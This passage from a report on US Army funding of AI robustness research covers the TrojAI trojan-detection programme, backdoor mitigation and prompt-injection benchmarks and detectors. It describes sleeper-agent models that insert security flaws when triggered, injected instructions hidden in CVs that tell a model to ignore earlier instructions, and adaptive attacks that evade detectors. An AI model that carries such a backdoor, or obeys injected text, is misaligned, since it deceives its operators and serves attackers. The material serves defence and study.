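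The rules reflected the situation of someone who has just acquired a model. The software could examine the network's weights and run it on a few clean examples. It could not look at the training data, compare the model with a clean original or ask a person for a judgement. The announcement also ruled out searching through every possible trigger.

For the first round, ARO and IARPA planned a test of 100 sealed models, half of them containing Trojans, with 24 hours to inspect them all, or about 15 minutes each. Every trigger would be a single-colour polygon covering 2 to 25 per cent of the object in the picture. The teams would first get about 1,000 labelled practice models. Later rounds could be much harder, with as few as three practice models, none containing Trojans, or with Trojans in only 2 per cent of the sealed models.

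The software was scored by log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. If it reports a 0.9 probability of a Trojan and there is one, the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If there isn't one, the software assigned a probability of only 0.1 to the correct answer, and the loss is 2.303. A program that reports 0.5 every time always has a loss of 0.693. The target was half that, or 0.347.

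A detector that always reports either 0.9 or 0.1 has to be right 73 per cent of the time to match the coin flip, and 89 per cent of the time to reach the target. Overconfidence raises the loss. A detector that is right nine times in ten meets the target if it reports 0.9 for its answers, with an average loss of 0.325, but misses it if it reports 0.99, with an average loss of 0.470. For a soldier deciding whether to trust a model, average loss is more useful than accuracy because it reflects whether the stated probability is reliable.

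### What worked and what defeated the detectors

TrojAI started in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the rounds widened from image classifiers in June 2020 to text models in 2021, object detectors and malware detectors in 2022, game-playing agents in 2023 and large language models in April 2024. The US standards agency, NIST, hosted a public leaderboard, so researchers without TrojAI funding could also submit detectors.

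Two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion, stood out. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's internal numbers without running the network. It is fast and did best on small models when the teams had practice models for comparison. In large networks, the traces of a Trojan became too faint to pick out. Trigger inversion works backwards to a pattern that sets off the Trojan, much as the Duke software did. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

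Neither approach transferred easily between kinds of model. A detector that worked on image classifiers often failed on text, and the teams had to do substantial new work for each kind. The sealed test could also overstate a detector's performance, because the practice models came from the same production process as the sealed ones. A detector could learn features specific to that process along with the general signs of a Trojan. A real buyer, by contrast, has one suspicious model and no labelled collection from the same attacker. The final report has a section on detectors that overfit in this way.

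Another problem was "natural Trojans", accidental weaknesses of the kind that Fields called natural triggers. In 2019 ARO and IARPA expected such flaws to produce some false alarms, and hoped to keep them rare by using large, robust triggers and by training the models to resist adversarial examples. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop these flaws anyway and that attackers can potentially exploit them. The scoring still treats their detection as an error, so a detector that reports 0.9 for an untampered model receives a loss of 2.303, even if it has found a flaw that an attacker could use.

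Throwing away an expensive model because it contains a Trojan is often impractical, so the programme's second phase added mitigation, which means removing or blocking a Trojan without harming the model's ordinary performance. The programme ran mitigation rounds for image classifiers in June 2024 and for language models that October. The methods included rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning inputs before they reach the model, and correcting the model itself. They reduced the threat, but the final report calls complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. Qiao expected removal to be simple, but this has not been true for larger models and more varied triggers.

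The conclusions about language models are the most pessimistic. An inversion program can adjust a pixel in small steps and measure the effect, but it can't gradually change one word or word fragment into another. The possible texts are also far too numerous to search, and the trigger may be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues write that these conditions make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

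Their review of outside research adds to the concern. In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers built models that behave helpfully when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert security flaws into code when it gives 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training the models on adversarial prompts sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely. Another group poisoned 0.1 per cent of a language model's initial training data and found that three of the four kinds of attack it tested persisted through later safety training.

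The final report isn't a fully independent audit, since its authors include IARPA's programme manager and the teams that built the detectors, as well as the testers. Still, its unfavourable findings are credible because the people reporting them had reason to hope for better ones. To predict how a detector will do on an unfamiliar model, I would trust a modest score from the sealed rounds over a high one from researchers who picked their own triggers.

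### Attackers who know about the detector

A sealed test hides the models from the people who write the detector, but it does not include adaptive attacks, which are tuned to a specific defence and have defeated many published ones. Kaur and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2025, researchers tuned attacks to each of a dozen recent defences for language models and broke most of the defences. Backdoor defences have the same weakness. Qiao and colleagues note that removing the neurons that respond to a trigger does not work against an attacker who planned for it.

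Kantaros and colleagues tested VisionGuard against attackers who know the classifier but not the detector. They argue that an attack that accounts for the detector takes too much computing to carry out on live video, and that an attacker is very unlikely to obtain complete information about the system. In the first version of the paper, they conceded that an informed attacker might get through, and suggested choosing the detector's image changes at random so that attackers couldn't plan for a particular one.

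The argument about computing time is reasonable for digital noise, which the attacker has to calculate as each frame arrives. It does not work for stickers, because an attacker can spend weeks designing one before putting it on the sign and can include the detector in the calculation. Random changes to the detector may not hinder the attacker much either, since the method used to design these stickers already averages over many angles, distances and lighting conditions, and could in principle average over those changes too. The remaining protection is secrecy, which is unreliable for equipment that an enemy may capture.

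TrojAI only partly addressed the problem because the U.S. Army Research Office excluded the invention of new attacks that evade detection, although testers could use such attacks once others had published them. TrojAI's scores therefore measure performance against known techniques. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up their own teams to attack models before deployment, and combine checks on a model's origin with input filtering and continuous monitoring in use.

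## What award records and paper acknowledgements show

Researchers usually name their funders in a few lines at the end of a paper, often with an award number. For many robustness papers, these lines are the most easily found public evidence of a link to ARO, but they are easy to misread.

### How to read an award number

Neil Gong's group at Duke credits ARO grant W911NF2110182 in two papers. The Defense Department's rule for building such grant numbers is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

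| Characters | In this number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | W911NF | The contracting office that made the award |
| 7 and 8 | 21 | The fiscal year of the number, here October 2020 to September 2021 |
| 9 | 1 | A grant (2 means a cooperative agreement) |
| 10 to 13 | 0182 | A serial number |

The Defense Department expects to be substantially involved in research under a cooperative agreement, but not under a grant. W911NF2110182 is probably the early-career award that Duke announced in April 2021, because its year and type fit, although neither paper names the programme.

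The W911NF prefix belongs to an office that handles paperwork for many parts of the Army. In a contract form for the consultancy Deloitte, U.S. Army Contracting Command (2023) gives W911NF as the code for its office at Research Triangle Park, North Carolina. The same office issued a call for basic research from the Army's behavioural and social science institute, also under a W911NF number. The prefix therefore identifies the office that signed the award, but the money may have come from elsewhere.

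ARL's cooperative agreements also carry the W911NF prefix. Rose and Oprea, for example, credit ARL agreement W911NF-24-2-0115 and do not mention ARO. The TrojAI call is numbered W911NF-19-S-0012, where the S in ninth place marks a broad agency announcement. The text of the call, in Intelligence Community News' *Army posts TrojAI program information*, describes ARO as working "in partnership with" IARPA. The number does not show how the two agencies divided the cost.

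The ninth character of an ARO award number can be a 1 or a 2, so it doesn't reliably separate ARO awards from those of the rest of ARL. Among physics papers, *All-optical Loss-tolerant Distributed Quantum Sensing* (2024) acknowledges an ARO MURI award that has a 1 there, and *Qumus* (2026) acknowledges one that has a 2. ARO also planned to award cooperative agreements under its *Staff Research Program* (2025).

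Official spending records are better evidence. Under the eCFR rules, one part of the Defense Department can commit another's money, but its report must then show the programme that supplied the funds. These reports feed the public database USASpending.gov. But the programme listing can be too broad to identify ARO, because ARO's staff programme and the behavioural institute's call both use listing 12.431, "Basic Scientific Research". The funding office field is more useful when a record includes it. For example, one contract record on HigherGov, a website that republishes government award data, lists W911NF as the awarding office and W36QYT as the funding office.

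### A sample of acknowledgements

The table below is an illustrative sample, so it cannot show what share of robustness research ARO supports. Four of the papers are about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will process. Gong's group wrote two of them, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) and *DataSentinel* (2025). The other two, *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) and *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), list no Army funding and are included for comparison.

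| Paper | Army award | Other funders | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* | ARO, W911NF2110182 | National Science Foundation (NSF), Microsoft cloud credits | Common test for attacks and defences |
| *DataSentinel* | ARO, W911NF2110182 | NSF | Detector for injected instructions |
| Rezaei and colleagues | "Army Grant", W911NF2120076 | NSF, NIST, DARPA, Office of Naval Research | Run-off vote against data poisoning |
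| Rose and Oprea | ARL, W911NF-24-2-0115 | NSF, Good Ventures Foundation | Certificates against backdoors |
| *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* | None listed | NSF, Google, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, Homeland Security, IBM | Defence against prompt injection |
| *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* | None listed | National AI computing pilot, Standing Up to POTS, Amazon-Illinois centre | Study of the costs of such defences |

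The sample also includes two papers from Insup Lee's group at Penn. Lin and colleagues credit an ARO grant for SuperStAR, while the first version of the VisionGuard paper credits DARPA.

The run-off paper, from Soheil Feizi's group, leaves much about its funding unclear. Rezaei and colleagues describe W911NF2120076 as a grant, but its ninth character marks a cooperative agreement. The number also dates from fiscal 2021, so this is not the early-career award that Maryland announced in 2023. The paper does not specify which part of the Army paid. For their DARPA support, Rezaei and colleagues cite HR001119S0026, the number of the call for DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), which identifies the programme but not the award.

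### From image attacks to prompt injection

Suppose a company instructs a language model to assess job applicants' CVs, and one applicant adds a sentence to their CV telling the model to recommend them. The model receives both instructions as text and may follow the applicant's.

For the 2023 benchmark, Liu, Jia and colleagues chose seven ordinary tasks, such as spam detection, grammar correction and summarising. Each served both as the task the model was supposed to do and as the one the attacker wanted instead, which gave 49 combinations. The benchmark scored attacks out of 1 by how well the model did the attacker's task. Against Google's PaLM 2, adding only the attacker's instruction scored 0.62. The score rose to 0.71 when the attacker also used special characters, told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and faked a completed answer.

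None of the detectors tested was good enough. The best was known-answer detection, in which a second language model is told to repeat a secret code and ignore the text that follows. If the code is missing from its output, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. But the method missed many injected instructions that the main model followed, because the second model ignored them and repeated the code.

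*DataSentinel* trains a second model to be easier to hijack, which makes it useful as a detector. The training alternates between searching for an injected prompt that controls the main model without disturbing the detector and adjusting the detector to catch that prompt.

The researchers then tested their detector against an attacker who knew both models and the wording of the check, but not the secret code. When the attacker wanted the model to judge a text's sentiment instead of doing its assigned job, the detector missed at most 6 per cent of attacks optimised against it on six of the seven jobs. Ordinary known-answer detection missed between 18 and 53 per cent on the same six.

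On the seventh job, DataSentinel missed 87 per cent of attacks. The model's assigned job was already sentiment analysis, and the attacker only wanted a different answer. The attacker needs no hidden instruction for this and can adjust the wording until the model misreads the text. Such text is an ordinary adversarial example, the problem that Gong's early-career award was meant to address with proofs.

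The results for the other six jobs also need some caution, because each optimised attack ran for only 50 rounds and the researchers list stronger attacks as future work. The detector may also raise a false alarm when a document contains a legitimate instruction, such as a chatbot user's explanation of how to handle an attached text.

Detection alone still leaves the user without an answer, as noted in the 2023 benchmark. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a modified DataSentinel to find and remove the injected passages. On most tasks, the model then regained 85 to 100 per cent of its normal performance. In another test, the attacker split an injected prompt across three of the ten reviews for each product. With one type of attack, the method missed 2 per cent of the malicious reviews and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the genuine ones. *PromptLocate* reused a method from ARO-supported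 work within months, though ARO's support for DataSentinel doesn't make *PromptLocate* an ARO-funded paper.

### Other defence money for the same problems

ARO's awards to Penn, Gong, Feizi and Duke's backdoor team add up to $6.78 million, of which $6 million is Penn's MURI grant. The total excludes TrojAI and any awards that ARO or the universities did not publicise. Other defence agencies have made awards of similar size or larger.

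DARPA gave a Maryland team led by Tom Goldstein $3.1 million over four years, according to the University of Maryland's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. That is about $775,000 a year for a team of six faculty members, compared with the $120,000 a year that ARO gave Feizi at the same university. The two projects overlap heavily in subject. Goldstein's team planned to work on altered inputs and poisoned training data, and wanted defences backed by proofs as well as good test results. It also planned to study copyright detectors and stock-market bots, which have no obvious connection to a battlefield.

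The Air Force put $5 million into a centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2018. Million-Weaver and Nienow (2018) report in *Air Force-backed center to make machine learning more independent, predictable, secure* that protection from attack was one of its four aims. The others were choosing more informative training data, making learning more efficient by using ideas from how the brain works, and keeping algorithms predictable when data are corrupt or incomplete. Therefore, only part of the $5 million is comparable with ARO's adversarial work.

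ARL's own university awards are closer to military use. Purdue University's *Research to bring more secure software for autonomous battlefield operations* (2020) describes a project with Princeton worth up to $3.7 million over five years. Its prototype, SCRAMBLE, was to combine learning algorithms that tolerate manipulated data, explanations that help soldiers decide whether to trust a machine, and secure computing spread across drones, tanks and backpacks. Prateek Mittal at Princeton led the work on manipulated data. ARL researchers were to evaluate the prototype on the laboratory's autonomous battlefield test bed, a step the announcements of ARO's early-career awards do not mention. The money came through ARL's AI institute, so a paper from Mittal's group that credits this project would not be evidence of ARO funding.

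ARL gave the largest award, $72 million, to a consortium led by Carnegie Mellon University. This was more than ten times the ARO total above, but it funded a much wider programme that included robotics, networking and human-machine teams. Route Fifty's *ARL taps universities for battlefield AI research* lists "adversarial learning to defeat the enemy's AI" among its subjects. That aim is offensive, whereas the ARO awards described here are mainly for defence.

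Somesh Jha at Wisconsin leads another MURI project, on teams of human analysts and machine-learning bots that defend computer networks. The bots filter intrusion logs and network traffic so that analysts can concentrate on harder decisions. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Building better human-bot cybersecurity teams*, most research on robust models deals with images and audio, while Jha's group wants models that withstand attacks in malware and network data. The researchers also plan to study how analysts picture the bots' behaviour and how human-bot teams can adapt to attackers who are also learning. Four American and three Australian universities take part, and the Australian government funds the Australian share.

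It is not clear that ARO manages the University of Wisconsin-Madison's MURI grant. All three services share the MURI program, and the university does not say which one manages this grant. This report therefore does not count the project as ARO-funded.

### What a funding credit leaves out

An acknowledgement is good evidence that an award supported some of the people or work behind a paper, but it doesn't show how much. Rezaei and colleagues list six awards from five funders without saying which work each one supported, so the Army's share could be a student's salary for a year or for a month. Computing costs don't help much in estimating that share. Training DataSentinel's detector once took about three hours on one graphics processor, at a cost the researchers put at $0.90, so most of the money probably paid for people's time.

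It is harder still to know what would have happened without ARO. The two comparison papers on prompt injection list support from public agencies, charities and technology companies, but none from the Army. Companies that sell language models have their own reasons to pay for such research, so the subject would almost certainly have attracted attention anyway. Poisoning certificates have less obvious commercial value, but Levine and Feizi's early paper and the bagging paper from Gong's group also list no Army grant. This suggests ARO mostly added money to fields that already existed. Its funding may still have determined whether a particular student joined a project, or whether a group could spend another two years on it.

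A credit in a paper does not show that the military uses the research either. *Machine learning assisted quantum state estimation* (2020) includes a typical ARL notice, which states that the conclusions are the authors' own and do not represent official policy. The notice also allows the government to reproduce the paper, but that does not show that the government uses the method. Evidence that the Army uses a defence would have to come from a test report, a purchase or a description of a fielded system.

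### Does military money steer academic AI?

People who worry that ARO steers research can point to its published topics and its managers' early influence over proposals. A researcher who needs to pay students has a reason to choose one of those topics. This can change what a field studies without anyone interfering with the results, and the change would not be visible in any single paper.

The case for such funding is that the results are useful to everyone. Robert Nowak, who led the Air Force centre at Wisconsin, told Million-Weaver and Nienow that its algorithms would benefit civilians as well as national defence. The legal definition of a grant also gives this view some support, because the eCFR requires a grant's main purpose to be supporting a public purpose authorised by law, not acquiring something for the Defense Department's direct benefit. A cooperative agreement has the same public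 purpose but gives the department a larger part in the work, so the department has more room to steer the Purdue project than the research under Gong's grant.

Gong's papers suggest that ARO's control was loose. If W911NF2110182 is the early-career award, ARO chose to fund a project on provable security and was later acknowledged in two papers on prompt injection that contain no such proofs. Their test tasks included spam detection and grammar correction. The group made its benchmark public, so companies can use it to test products, but attackers can use it too. However, NSF also funded these papers, and the change of subject may simply reflect the arrival of ChatGPT.

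A stronger test would compare researchers who won ARO grants with similar applicants who narrowly missed out, to see whether their research topics diverged afterwards. Public award records list only the winners, so ARO would have to release data on unsuccessful applicants.
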